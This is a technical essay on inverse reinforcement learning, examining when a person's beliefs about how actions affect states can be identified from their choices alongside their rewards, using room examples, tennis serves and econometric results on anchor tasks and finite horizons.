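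The difference also affects how an assistant should help them. Reddy and colleagues designed an assistant that infers which next state the user expects from a button press, then takes the real action most likely to lead there. When Ben presses "go", the assistant should move him to the other room. When Ana presses it, she expects to stay put 95% of the time, so the assistant should usually leave her where she is. But the assistant cannot determine from the user's choices, however many are recorded, whether it is helping Ana or Ben.

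### When a reference action is credible

Staying put is a natural reference action on a map or a board, because a person can hardly be wrong about what happens if they don't move. Kang lets the reference action vary by state, and the derivation above needs only one action in each state whose consequences the person understands.

An action that ends the task can work even better. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction and can stop at any episode. Lee and colleagues assume that stopping is final and brings a reward of 0. If readers believe this too, the soft value of carrying on from any episode is −log π(stop | s), so the researcher can estimate it from how rarely people stop there. Readers who plan to come back later would violate the assumption that stopping is final.

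In Kang's example of replacing a bus engine, replacement is the reference action, and the researcher treats its cost as known. Replacement could also be a good reference for beliefs, since a mechanic who is unsure how fast an old engine wears out still knows that a new one has no wear. These assumptions are separate, because economists usually need to know what the reference action is worth to the person in the current period, whereas here the researcher needs to know what the person thinks it leads to.

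"Do nothing" is a poor reference action in Lunar Lander because players seem to misjudge how fast the craft falls with its engines off. Treating free fall as known would force the whole mistake into the estimated effects of the engines.

The two-room example shows roughly how large such errors can be. Suppose the researcher assumes that waiting keeps people in place. If someone thinks that waiting switches rooms 5% of the time, and has the same G as Ana, they must think that going works 14.5% of the time. The researcher will infer that they think it works 5% of the time. Each percentage point of error about waiting causes an error of 1.9 points about going, and the model still fits perfectly.

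The researcher can sometimes detect a bad choice from the data. If waiting keeps a person in place, someone who waits forever spends no time in any other state, and no action can reduce that time further. Every off-diagonal entry of G must then be zero or positive. A person who thinks that waiting switches rooms 30% of the time, and that "go" holds them in place, would produce off-diagonal entries of −0.42, and the researcher would know that something was wrong. But everyone on the line between Ana and Ben passes this test, so passing it is weak evidence that the choice was right.

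### Noise and patience

The derivation also assumes a particular noise distribution, under which the softmax formula converts choice frequencies into differences in value and the log-sum-exp measures how much the person expects to gain from future choices. Magnac and Thesmar carry out the same conversion for any known noise distribution, so a different one would change the formulas for d_k,a and a_k but not the definition of G. The researcher still has to specify the distribution.

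Even with the softmax form, the inferred belief depends on the amount of noise. So far, one unit of reward has changed the log-odds by one. If Ana's choices were less noisy and one unit changed them by two, her log-odds of going in the first task would be 0.62. A researcher who still assumed a change of one would conclude that she thinks "go" works 18% of the time, when she actually thinks it works 5% of the time.

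The researcher can avoid this mistake when the rewards are known. They can set a task in which the rooms are equally good and "go" earns a reward of 1 wherever the person is. Since it doesn't matter where the person ends up, their belief about the dynamics doesn't affect the choice, and the log-odds measure how strongly they respond to one unit of reward. This one task doesn't test the softmax shape, but repeating it with different rewards for "go" would. If the shape is right, the log-odds should rise in proportion to the reward.

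The discount factor enters at a later stage. Neither d_k,a nor a_k contains γ, so the researcher can estimate G without knowing how patient the person is. Converting G into a belief does require γ. If waiting keeps people in place, the G in the two-room example implies that

g = 0.45(1 − γ)/γ

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the person thinks that "go" works 5% of the time. With γ = 0.8 they think it works 11% of the time, and with γ = 0.99, 0.5%. Any γ from 0.31 upwards gives a possible belief, because a patient person who doubts the button behaves the same way as an impatient person who trusts it. When staying put is the reference, though, changing γ scales the believed effects of all actions by the same factor, so the researcher can still tell that the person thinks one button works twice as often as another.

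Magnac and Thesmar cite a proof by Charles Manski that with unrestricted rewards, any choices that fit a forward-looking model also fit one in which the person ignores the future. Known rewards rule out this extreme, since a person who ignored the future would have a G of zero, but they don't narrow down γ much further.

A reward can also fail to be "known" in the sense the derivation needs. Reddy and colleagues let rewards depend on the state the person reaches, so the reward a person expects from an action depends on B. If the reward depends only on the state reached, it can be converted to a reward for being in that state, because giving a reward on arrival leads to the same choices as giving that reward divided by γ at the next step. This conversion doesn't work in general if the reward depends on the starting state, the action and the destination together.

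### Beliefs about tennis serves

A researcher with no credible reference action can instead restrict the form of the belief. In the two-room example, if the researcher assumed that the two buttons have opposite effects, so that w and g add up to 1, the only answer left would be w = 0.33 and g = 0.67. But this assumption is false for both Ana and Ben, so the answer would be wrong for both. Other restrictions may not narrow the answer at all. The action-intent prior, for example, assumes that the person can only mix up the effects of real actions. If waiting really keeps people in place and going really switches rooms, this prior would allow every belief on the line.

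Professional tennis is a real case where the belief is restricted and the reward, winning the service game, is known. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies whether servers aim at the receiver's left, right or body. Its main analysis covers ten pairings of top players on hard courts, such as Rafael Nadal serving to Novak Djokovic. The model doesn't need a discount factor because a game almost certainly ends after a finite number of serves.

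The rules determine how the score changes after each point, which leaves two kinds of server belief to estimate: the chance that a serve lands in, and the chance of winning the rally if it does. The model has 298 states, which record the score, whether this is a first or second serve, and the directions of the last two first serves. With three directions in each state, an unrestricted belief would have 1,788 probabilities. Anderson and colleagues typically have only 100 to 200 service games per pairing, so they use 32 parameters. These depend on the serve's direction, the side of the court, whether it is a first or second serve, and whether it repeats the direction of the previous first serve to the same side. One more parameter sets the amount of noise.

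These beliefs do not depend on the score, so a player serving at 40–15 has the same beliefs about serves as at 15–40, although the point matters more at some scores. In effect, this is a shared-belief assumption within a single game, where the score, rather than a new task, changes the stakes.

Choices alone would still not be enough to identify the server's beliefs. In the simplest version of the model, the server considers only the chance of winning the point with the current serve. Adding five percentage points to that chance for all three directions would leave every choice the same. This is the problem of the reference action again, since the believed effects of all three directions are unknown. Anderson and colleagues address it by also using the results of the serves. The same 32 parameters have to fit both where the player served and what happened next, so the estimated beliefs are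 a compromise between those that best explain the choices and the probabilities that best explain the results.

When the researchers estimate the outcome probabilities from results alone, some directions are clearly better than others, yet the players keep mixing all three. In the models, this is mainly because the players' beliefs make the directions look almost equally good, with very little noise in their choices. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the servers' main problem is false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than an inability to find the best plan. They calculate that the best plan under the estimated true probabilities would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 92%, at least until Djokovic adapted.

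How far ahead the server looks matters here much as the discount factor did for Ana. Anderson and colleagues fit one model in which the player tries to win the current point and another in which he plans for the whole game. For Nadal serving to Roger Federer, the estimated beliefs imply that he wins 81% of his service games under the point-by-point model, but only 64% under the whole-game model. He actually won 79%. The whole-game model fits best for only one of the ten pairings, and they reject it for most of the others because the estimated beliefs are too pessimistic. They could reject it only because they had a record of who won. From the serve directions alone, a player who plans for the whole game and underrates himself could look the same as one who thinks a point at a time and judges his chances correctly.

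## What many tasks reveal when their rewards are unknown

Researchers usually use inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards they don't know. Suppose a researcher knows none of the rewards but can watch the same person in unlimited tasks for unlimited time. If the rewards may depend on the action taken, the person's behavior reveals nothing about their belief about the dynamics. If the rewards depend only on the state, the behavior reveals part of that belief, but the researcher still can't distinguish someone with a weak preference who trusts the controls from someone with a strong preference who doubts them.

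### When rewards may depend on the action

For a single task, the formula of Cao and colleagues supplies a reward to go with every belief. The same construction works for any number of tasks. Pick any belief B and, for each task, any list of values V_k. Then the reward

r_k(s, a) = log π_k(a | s) + V_k(s) − γ Σ_s′ B(s′ | s, a) V_k(s′)

makes the observed choices in task k exactly soft-optimal. To check this, put the reward into the soft Bellman equation. The B terms cancel and leave Q_k(s, a) = log π_k(a | s) + V_k(s). The exponentials of these Q-values add up to exp V_k(s), as the model requires.

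The person has the same belief B in every task, but no equation links the reward in one task to the reward in another. Adding tasks therefore can't rule out any belief that the first task allowed. A better algorithm would not help, because the ambiguity comes from the model and remains whichever estimator the researcher uses. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes this point about the simpler case in which the researcher knows the dynamics.

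The wrong belief does leave a trace in the inferred rewards. Suppose the researcher has the right values but assumes a belief B′ instead of B. The inferred reward then exceeds the true one by

γ Σ_s′ [B(s′ | s, a) − B′(s′ | s, a)] V_k(s′)

The lander player thinks the side engine reaches the left pad 70% of the time. In a task where the left pad is worth 4 and the right pad 0, a researcher who assumes the player thinks 50% will add 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.72 to the reward for firing. If the pads' values are swapped in another task, the researcher will subtract 0.72. The player then seems to enjoy firing the engine when the left pad is worth more and dislike it when the right pad is. Real tastes are seldom like this, so it seems natural to forbid such rewards.

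### When rewards depend only on the state

A state-only reward r_k(s) adds the same amount to the Q-value of every action in a state, so it cancels out of the log-odds. With action 0 as the comparison, the soft Bellman equation gives

log [π_k(a | s) / π_k(0 | s)] = γ Σ_s′ [B(s′ | s, a) − B(s′ | s, 0)] V_k(s′)

The researcher can stack these equations for all tasks. Let L hold the log-odds, with one column per task and one row for each combination of a state and an action other than action 0. Let D hold the differences in square brackets, with the same rows as L and one column per next state. Let V hold the values, with one row per state and one column per task. Then

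L = γDV

The researcher observes only L. For any invertible matrix M, replacing D with DM⁻¹ and V with MV leaves the product unchanged. The new values also belong to a legitimate state-only reward, since for any belief B′ and values V′_k the reward

r′_k(s) = V′_k(s) − log Σ_a exp(γ Σ_s′ B′(s′ | s, a) V′_k(s′))

satisfies the soft Bellman equation. The only restriction on M is that the new D must still consist of differences between probabilities. Its rows must add up to zero, and none of the implied probabilities may be negative. More tasks add columns to L and V, but the same M works for all of them.

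Adding a constant to every value in a task changes nothing, so M has (|S| − 1)² free numbers that matter, which is 2,304 in Reddy and colleagues' grid world. Unlimited tasks therefore supply 4,752 numbers about the belief, instead of 7,056 if the rewards were known.

These 4,752 numbers describe how the buttons compare with each other. If the person thinks one button shifts the odds of every outcome half as much as another does, its log-odds will be half as large in every task, and no choice of M can change this. So with varied enough tasks, the researcher can learn that the person thinks one button is twice as effective as another, or that two buttons do the same thing, but not how effective the person thinks either one is.

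### Weak controls or strong wishes

The simplest trade multiplies all the believed differences by some number c and divides all the values by c. If c is between 0 and 1, the result is always a possible belief. Under this new belief, with probability c each action works as it did under the old belief, and otherwise it has the same effect as action 0.

Ana, from the two-room example, thinks that waiting keeps her where she is and that "go" works 5% of the time. When room 2 is worth 1 more per step than room 1, her log-odds of going are 0.31 in room 1 and −0.31 in room 2. Now suppose a researcher thinks she believes "go" works with some other probability p. To explain the same choices, the difference in value between the rooms must be 0.31/(0.9p). If waiting keeps her in place, the difference in reward is

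0.1 × 0.31/(0.9p) + 0.31

For p = 5% this gives the true reward difference, 1. For p = 2.5% it gives 1.69. The difference would be 0.34 if Ana trusted the button completely and 3.76 if she thought it worked 1% of the time. The researcher can tell that she prefers room 2, but can't put an upper limit on how much. A second task in which she cares three times as much would not help, because using 2.5% instead of 5% would multiply that difference by 1.69 as well.

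With two rooms, the researcher gets the order of preference right, but with more rooms the order can be wrong too. Suppose "go" leads from room 1 to room 2, from room 2 to room 3, and from room 3 back to room 1. The person thinks "go" works 10% of the time and that waiting keeps them in place. The rewards are 0 in room 1, −0.52 in room 2 and 5.21 in room 3. This person chooses "go" 71% of the time in room 1, 94% in room 2 and 3% in room 3. A researcher who thinks the person believes "go" works 5% of the time will fit these choices perfectly with rewards of 0, 0.48 and 9.21. The person dislikes room 2 and passes through it to reach room 3, but the researcher concludes that room 2 is better than room 1, so an assistant using the researcher's rewards would choose the wrong room if it had to confine the person to room 1 or room 2.

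Decision theorists have known about a similar trade for decades. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year, and she values money more if he recovers, because they could spend it together. Her bets reveal only the probability of each outcome multiplied by the value of money in it. If money were worth nine times as much to her after a recovery, she would bet as though he had an even chance of recovering. The statistician Leonard Savage's theory derives beliefs from choices by assuming that the value of money doesn't vary in this way. He admitted in a letter that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

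A wrong belief paired with a matching wrong utility still predicts the same choices, so some theorists replied that the problem is harmless. Tsakas answers that people also use beliefs for other purposes, such as taking an expert's advice about house prices. Inferred rewards have other uses too. Both explanations of the three-room behaviour predict what the person will do with the same buttons, but someone using the inferred rewards to choose a room for that person would pick a different room under each explanation.

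### Reversed controls and reversed wishes

The second trade changes the sign of D and V. With two buttons, this means swapping the beliefs about them and reversing every value. Ana's opposite thinks that "go" keeps her in place and that waiting switches rooms 5% of the time. She also prefers room 1 by exactly as much as Ana prefers room 2. Both women press the same buttons equally often, and each new task in which Ana's preference changes has a counterpart for her opposite. (With more than two rooms the values are still exact opposites, but the rewards are only roughly so.)

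A similar person exists for any number of buttons. With four buttons, this person thinks each one does what Ana would expect from one of the other three, chosen at random, and their values are hers reversed and tripled. The random choice makes the buttons differ only a third as much, and the tripled values offset this.

Knowing that waiting keeps the person in place rules out the reversed explanation, because "go" would have to be less likely than waiting to reach the other room, and waiting never reaches it. But this doesn't settle the scale, since the person could still have any degree of confidence in "go". Knowing which rooms are next to each other doesn't settle it either, because weakening a button doesn't add any new destinations.

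### A more general impossibility result

The impossibility proof mentioned earlier, that any reward fits any behaviour, comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017). They define a planner as any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so the planner includes the person's false beliefs and all their other biases.

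Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, three useless explanations are among the simplest, because each requires little more than a description of the behaviour itself. In the first, the person has no preferences and just behaves this way. In the second, the person cares only about the present step and gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do. In the third, the person is rewarded for everything they don't do, and always picks the action with the lowest reward.

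They argue less formally that any explanation a human would find reasonable must be more complicated, because it would have to specify details such as how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for a product, and why the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a reasonable explanation also produces one that is about as simple, but its reward favors the opposite of what the person wants.

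In the soft-optimal model, the second useless explanation is a reward for the button presses themselves, log π. A person with reversed beliefs about the dynamics can also act like someone who picks the worst action. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the reversed belief, because "the left button goes right" takes no longer to describe than "the left button goes left".

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that watching the person in many tasks does not necessarily solve the problem. If behaviour differs between tasks in the same environment, assuming a shared planner rules out the explanation that the person ignores rewards. But a researcher can still use any one-to-one rule to replace each reward function with another, and assume a planner that first undoes the replacement and then plans as the real person does. This explanation predicts the same behaviour as the true one in every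 task. In Shah and colleagues' example, the rule reverses the sign of the reward and the person minimises the result.

Trading D against V is also a form of relabelling, and it is harder to rule out. Shah and colleagues could dismiss the reward-minimiser because such a person plans perversely, but both people in the three-room example pursue their own rewards sensibly, and their beliefs differ by only five percentage points.

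Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions that researchers need "normative assumptions". They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

### Using tasks with known rewards

Anchor tasks remove the freedom to choose M. If the researcher also knows the believed consequences of action 0, they know the values in each anchor task. M can then change these values only by adding a constant. If the anchor tasks are varied enough, M must be the identity matrix.

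In the two-room example, one anchor task is enough to identify Ana's belief. If the researcher knows that room 2 is worth 1 more than room 1, log-odds of 0.31 mean that Ana thinks "go" works 5% of the time. If her log-odds are 0.62 in a second task with an unknown reward, room 2 must be worth 2 more than room 1 in that task. Without a reference action, anchor tasks still identify the matrix G, which is enough to infer a state-only reward up to a constant, provided the actions affect the states in enough different ways.

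An anchor task doesn't have to resemble the others. Tsakas proposes having the person bet on a separate question in which they have no stake. Suppose the paralysed husband is in a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting a placebo. The researcher asks his wife to bet twice on which treatment he got, once supposing that he recovers and once supposing that he doesn't. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he got, so these bets reveal her true beliefs.

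Suppose she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery from 10% to 30%. Her bets will then imply a 25% chance that he got the placebo if he recovers and a 56.25% chance if he doesn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average to the 50% the doctors told her, which is only possible if she gives him a 20% chance of recovery overall. Her estimate of his chance of recovery with the placebo is therefore 0.25 × 0.2/0.5 = 10%, which is the belief the researcher wanted. The method assumes that she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, though Tsakas describes how to correct for people who don't.

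### Using what the researcher knows about the rewards

A researcher who doesn't know any task's full reward may still know which features it depends on. For example, the reward might be a weighted sum of a few known features, such as being at the goal or standing on a hazard, with unknown weights that change between tasks. Knowing the features helps most when combined with a reference action.

Return to the three rooms, and suppose the researcher knows that rooms 1 and 2 are equally good, while the worth of room 3 varies from task to task. Waiting keeps the person in place, so the soft Bellman equation gives

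V_k(s) = [r_k(s) − log π_k(wait | s)] / (1 − γ)

If the person waits 30.2% of the time in room 1 and 11.9% in room 2, room 2's value is higher by 10 × log(30.2/11.9) = 9.3. The log-odds of going in room 1 are 0.84. If "go" can only lead from room 1 to room 2, the person must think it works 0.84/(0.9 × 9.3) = 10% of the time. The researcher can work this out without knowing what room 3 is worth. Assuming 5% would require different rewards in rooms 1 and 2, which contradicts what the researcher knows.

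This calculation also used the fact that "go" leads to only one other room. If the belief is unrestricted, each feature with an unknown weight still leaves at least |S| − 1 numbers undetermined. In the grid world with a single feature, that is 48 instead of 2,304. The features also have to describe the person's reward correctly. If the person secretly prefers room 2 to room 1, the calculation gives the wrong belief, and this one task doesn't reveal the error.

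### Assuming that the person is nearly right

The third remedy is a prior, an assumption in advance about which beliefs are likely. Shah and colleagues assume that the person is close to optimal. The equivalent for the shared-belief model is to assume that B is close to P.

Even a mild preference for accurate beliefs works well against reversed controls, because it selects the explanation in which the player understands the buttons over the one in which the player has them all backwards. If the player really has the controls backwards, they will appear to want the opposite of what they actually want.

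The prior helps much less with scale. Suppose "go" works 10% of the time and Ana thinks it works 5% of the time. Either belief, paired with suitable rewards, fits her choices perfectly in every task, so the data cannot move the estimate away from the prior. A researcher who favours accurate beliefs will conclude that Ana thinks "go" works 10% of the time and that room 2 is worth 0.66 more to her than room 1. That difference in worth is wrong by a third, and collecting more tasks will not correct it.

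### One reward with different amounts of time left

An and colleagues show that a researcher can sometimes infer both the belief and the reward without anchor tasks. Their theorems appear in a 2018 working paper, which they published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2021. The main version relies on a known final period getting closer, and it assumes the researcher knows the noise distribution and the discount factor. The rewards may depend on the action as well as the state.

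The method is easiest to follow with two rooms. Let x_n be the log-odds of "go" in room 1 when n more periods will follow the current one. Let m_n be the logarithm of how much likelier the person is to wait in room 2 than in room 1. Two unknown numbers describe the relevant parts of the belief:

- d is how much likelier the person thinks "go" is than waiting to take them from room 1 to room 2.
- e is how much likelier they think waiting is to leave them in room 2 if they start there than if they start in room 1.

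If u_n is the difference in value between room 2 and room 1, then

x_n = (reward difference between "go" and waiting in room 1) + γd u_(n−1)

u_n = (reward difference between waiting in room 2 and in room 1) + γe u_(n−1) − m_n

The rewards don't change over time, so they disappear when the researcher subtracts one period's equation from the next. Eliminating u_n as well leaves

x_(n+1) − x_n = γe (x_n − x_(n−1)) − γd (m_n − m_(n−1))

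The researcher observes everything here except γe and γd, so two such equations can determine both. For example, take a person who thinks that waiting keeps them in place and that "go" works half the time. Room 2 is worth 4 more per period than room 1, and each "go" costs 2. With one, two, three and four periods to come, the log-odds of going in room 1 are −0.20, 1.16, 2.00 and 2.45. The two equations are

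0.84 = 1.36γe − 0.85γd

0.44 = 0.84γe − 0.70γd

The solution is γe = 0.9 and γd = 0.45. With γ = 0.9, this gives e = 1 and d = 0.5. The value e = 1 is only possible if the person thinks waiting never switches rooms, so they must think "go" works half the time.

This doesn't contradict the negative results, because there the reward can change freely from task to task. Each new task brings new log-odds but also enough new rewards to explain them under any of the rival beliefs, whereas a new period brings new log-odds and no new rewards. The values in successive periods also have to follow from one another, and the researcher can't double them all because the term m_n in the second equation comes directly from the observed choices and wouldn't double. The same term is present in separate tasks, but there a change in the unknown reward can hide the mismatch.

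### The exact conditions

With |S| states, the numbers d and e become matrices with |S| − 1 rows and columns. An and colleagues' first theorem requires 2|S| consecutive periods, not including the final one, or 2|S| − 2 separate runs of three periods. It also has three substantive conditions:

- For at least one action, the matrix of believed differences from the reference action must be invertible. The person must think that the action's effects vary enough between states.
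- A square matrix of changes in the log-odds, with 2|S| − 2 rows, must be invertible. The researcher can test this with data. It fails if the choice probabilities don't change over time.
- The researcher must know what the person believes about the reference action in one state.

The last condition is necessary because the equations contain only differences between beliefs. If e were 0.6, the person might think that waiting in room 2 keeps them there 60% of the time and waiting in room 1 never moves them. They might also think that waiting in room 2 keeps them there 80% of the time and waiting in room 1 moves them 20% of the time. To show that such knowledge is sometimes available, An and colleagues cite a survey in which people's beliefs about their own survival match official statistics at age 68. In their study of women's employment, they assume that high-income households with a working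 wife judge their future income correctly.

The second theorem assumes that the researcher knows the beliefs about the reference action in every state, so it needs only |S| + 1 periods of data. Under this stronger assumption, a researcher with the longer run of data from the first theorem can also identify the discount factor. In the two-room example, a researcher who knows that e = 1 can read γ = 0.9 from the solution.

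Even fewer periods are needed if the final one is observed, because the person then has no future to plan for and the log-odds equal the differences in reward. The working paper gives 2|S| − 2 periods for the first case and |S| − 1 when the final period is included. Both counts appear to be one too low. With two states, the second count would be just the final period, when beliefs have no effect on behaviour.

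Finding the reward requires one more assumption. An and colleagues set the reward for the reference action to zero in every state and prove that this determines the other rewards. This assumption would be a poor choice for the two-room example, where waiting in room 2 is better than waiting in room 1.

### Identified in theory, invisible in practice

The second condition fails in Ana's original task. The rooms are mirror images, so m_n always equals x_n, and each change in her log-odds is 0.855 times the one before. Every pair of periods gives the same equation, which determines e − d but not e or d separately.

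If "go" costs Ana 0.5, the condition barely holds. The ratio of the change in m_n to the change in x_n is 0.7553 for the first equation and 0.7557 for the second, so the second equation adds almost no information. Someone else might hold a rather different belief. She thinks that in room 1, waiting has a 2% chance of taking her to room 2 and going has a 4.35% chance. In room 2, she expects to stay if she waits and to leave 2.35% of the time if she goes. If room 2 is worth 2.1 more to her, instead of 1, her log-odds over the first four periods differ from Ana's by about a millionth, which is too little for any realistic amount of data to distinguish them.

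*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) studies this gap between theory and practice. It considers firms whose payoffs stay the same across environments while their rivals' behaviour varies, and treats the dynamics as known. Three environments in which a rival enters the market with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can satisfy the rank condition but provide almost no information. In the simplest case, environments that are ten times more alike require about a hundred times as much data. In the paper's data on US airlines, even the best-measured effect of a rival on payoffs has an uncertainty interval of 52.7 units, although observed behaviour spans only 8.9. The paper's setting has no false beliefs, which would add more unknowns.

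An and colleagues' method suggests that a researcher with many tasks can get around the problem by giving each task a deadline. The rewards cancel within each task, so the equation for x_(n+1) holds in all of them with the same e and d, and the separate runs of three periods can come from different tasks. Ana's task without a cost gives γe − γd = 0.855, and her task with a cost of 0.5 gives γe − 0.755γd = 0.866. Together they imply the correct values, γe = 0.9 and γd = 0.045, and the researcher doesn't need to know the cost or what either room is worth. The woman with the different belief can now be distinguished from Ana in the task without a cost, where their log-odds differ by about 0.0003 after two periods. The difference is still small, but it is hundreds of times larger than before, and larger rewards would increase it.

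### When there is no final period

For tasks with no end, An and colleagues' third theorem uses a second state variable, w. The person must correctly understand how w changes, and the researcher must know this too. It might be an economy-wide quantity that the person can't influence. The person must also think that w and the original state change independently, given the action.

The researcher must know what the person believes the reference action would lead to in every state, and sets that action's reward to zero. As with known rewards, this gives the researcher all the long-run values. The rewards for other actions are unknown, but An and colleagues assume that they change linearly with w. Any curvature in how the log-odds vary with w must then come from the person's expectations about the future. The researcher measures this curvature at |S| values of w and solves linear equations for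 the belief. This works only if w takes at least |S| + 2 values and another matrix, which the researcher can calculate from the data, is invertible.

The method relies on the assumption that rewards are linear in w. If the person's enjoyment of an action levels off as w rises, the method will wrongly attribute this to the person's belief about the future. Setting the reference action's reward to zero is also riskier than usual, because it affects the calculated values and so can distort the inferred belief as well as the rewards.

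## How many tasks are needed and how they must differ

With no restrictions on the belief, identifying it takes one fewer anchor task than there are states. For a grid of 49 squares that is 48, and tasks with unknown rewards can't replace any of them. If the researcher can assume that each button moves the person at most one square, four tasks may be enough. In both cases the tasks must differ in a particular way.

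### Counting tasks with known rewards

A researcher who knows the rewards can learn the matrices G_a from choices, but nothing more about the belief. Each row of G_a has |S| entries that sum to zero, so it has |S| − 1 unknowns. Each task's list a_k supplies one equation per row, so the researcher needs |S| − 1 tasks in which no a_k is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. Extra actions don't raise this number, because each task supplies equations for all the actions at once.

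If the researcher also knows what the person expects from the reference action, the same tasks identify B itself. With two rooms, one task is enough, as it was for Ana.

The number of tasks needed falls quickly when the person thinks each action has only a few possible outcomes. Suppose the person on the 49-square grid can stay put or press one of four buttons, knows that staying put leaves them where they are, and thinks a button moves them at most one square. Each button can then lead to at most five squares, so each pair of square and button has at most four unknown probabilities. Staying put reveals the value of every square in every task, so four tasks can supply the four equations needed to find these probabilities. If the person also thinks the buttons work the same way everywhere, one task can be enough, since it gives up to 49 equations for each button's four unknowns.

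### Counting tasks with unknown weights

Now suppose each task has a state-only reward built from d known, non-constant features, with unknown weights that change from task to task. The researcher still knows what the person expects the reference action to do.

Without the features, the log-odds would leave a matrix M with (|S| − 1)² free numbers. The features restrict M, because each reward it produces must still be a weighted sum of them plus a constant. A reward has |S| numbers, of which the weights and the constant can absorb d + 1. Each task therefore imposes |S| − 1 − d restrictions, and K tasks can't impose enough of them unless

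K ≥ (|S| − 1)² / (|S| − 1 − d)

This equals |S| − 1 when d = 0 and grows without limit as d approaches |S| − 1, where the features can produce any reward.

Meeting this count is necessary but does not guarantee identification. In fact, if d is at least 1 and the belief is unrestricted, no number of tasks is enough. The restrictions are linear in the values V_k. After |S| − 1 tasks with independent values, the values in any further task are a weighted sum of the earlier ones plus a constant, so its restrictions follow from theirs. This leaves d(|S| − 1) numbers free for good. For the 49-square grid:

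| Unknown weights per task (d) | Tasks required by the count | Numbers never determined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 48 |
| 5 | 54 | 240 |
| 24 | 96 | 1,152 |
| 48 | no number is enough | 2,304 |

The last column assumes the person gives every outcome a nonzero probability. If they give some outcomes zero probability, some of the alternatives may be excluded because probabilities can't be negative.

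The three-room example shows how the count can mislead. The person thought "go" had a 10% chance of moving them to the next room in the circle, and the researcher didn't know what room 3 was worth, so d = 1 and the count gives four tasks.

A second person might agree with the first about room 1 but think that "go" in room 2 leads to room 3 10% of the time and back to room 1 5% of the time, and that "go" in room 3 leads to each of the other rooms 5% of the time. In every task, room 3 could be worth an amount that makes the second person choose exactly as the first does. In the task worked through earlier, it would have to be worth 0.47 more. The researcher therefore can't tell the two people apart, however many tasks there are. A single task identified the belief earlier only because the researcher knew that "go" leads to one other room.

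For the same reason, tasks with unknown weights don't reduce the number of anchor tasks that an unrestricted belief requires. Each anchor task determines the belief's effect on one pattern of values. The effect on any pattern that no anchor task covers remains undetermined, because a change in the weights can hide a change in the belief.

Restricting the belief works better. If the person believes that each button moves them at most one square and that the four buttons do sufficiently different things, M can only rescale all the values by the same factor. The features then determine that factor, unless the logarithm of how often the person stays put is a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, in every task. The belief has 672 unknown probabilities. With five features, each task supplies 196 log-odds and adds five unknown weights, so the researcher needs at least four tasks. Here too,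 meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee that the belief can be recovered.

### What makes tasks different

Two tasks can have different goals and still give the researcher almost the same information. To be informative together, their value functions must rank and space the possible outcomes differently.

Suppose the lander player believes that firing the side engine leads to the left, middle or right pad with probabilities the researcher doesn't know. As in the earlier examples, γ is 0.9. The researcher has 400 decisions from each task, and the player fires in about half of them, so the standard error of the log-odds of firing is 0.1. In the first task, the left pad is worth 4 and the others nothing. If only the middle pad is worth anything in the second task, and it is worth 4, the researcher can estimate the believed chance of reaching it to within about 3 percentage points. If the second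 task instead keeps the left pad at 4 and makes the middle pad worth 0.4, the log-odds in the two tasks differ by only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 times that chance. The error in the estimate is then 0.1 × √2/0.36, or 39 points, and matching the earlier accuracy would take 200 times as much data.

More tasks of the same kind don't solve this. With a fourth pad, there could be twenty tasks in which the left pad's value falls in equal steps from 4 to 2.1, the next pad's value rises from 0 to 1.9, and the other two pads are always worthless. Every task is a mixture of the first and the last, so the twenty count as two, and we can't use them to tell how the player divides the remaining probability between the two worthless pads. Goals packed into one corner of a grid have a similar problem because they all require nearly the same moves from anywhere else on the grid.

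A rank test won't reliably detect tasks that are nearly identical. Rank counts the independent directions in a matrix, and Rolland and colleagues warn that it is very sensitive to small errors in the entries. Sampling noise alone can make twenty copies of one task look independent. For the reverse problem, with one reward and several environments, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which the environments pass the rank test but the inferred reward still performs very badly in a new environment. This can happen because real data only yield a reward for which the demonstrators are approximately optimal.

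A more useful check is to remove the constants from the matrix of value functions and then calculate its singular values. These measure how much the tasks vary in each independent direction, so the researcher can count only the directions in which the variation exceeds the noise.

Villin and colleagues do something similar for environments. They measure how strongly the person's policy would respond to a small change in the reward in each direction. A weak response means that many demonstrations are needed to learn the reward in that direction, and if there is no response, no number will be enough. Each demonstration also leaves less to learn from similar environments, so their method tends to select a different kind next. A researcher could choose tasks the same way, by calculating how the policy would respond to changes in B.

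Researchers can sometimes infer what a person wants in a new task without knowing the person's whole belief about the dynamics. If the values in the new task are a mixture of those in earlier anchor tasks, the earlier data show how the belief affects choices in the new task. Twenty goals in one corner may therefore be enough to infer what someone wants in that corner. Rolland and colleagues prove a related result, that demonstrations in two environments can sometimes be enough to train an optimal agent for a third, even when they don't identify the reward. These guarantees don't hold outside the range of the data. Villin and colleagues' error bound for unfamiliar environments includes a bias that more demonstrations don't remove.

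### Rare choices and unvisited states

All these counts assume that the researcher knows the choice probabilities exactly. With N decisions in a state and two actions, the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(Nq(1 − q)), where q is the share of decisions in which the person chooses one particular action. For 400 decisions, this is 0.1 when the person is evenly split but 0.5 when they choose one action 99% of the time. Estimating the log-odds equally precisely in the second case takes about 25 times as many decisions.

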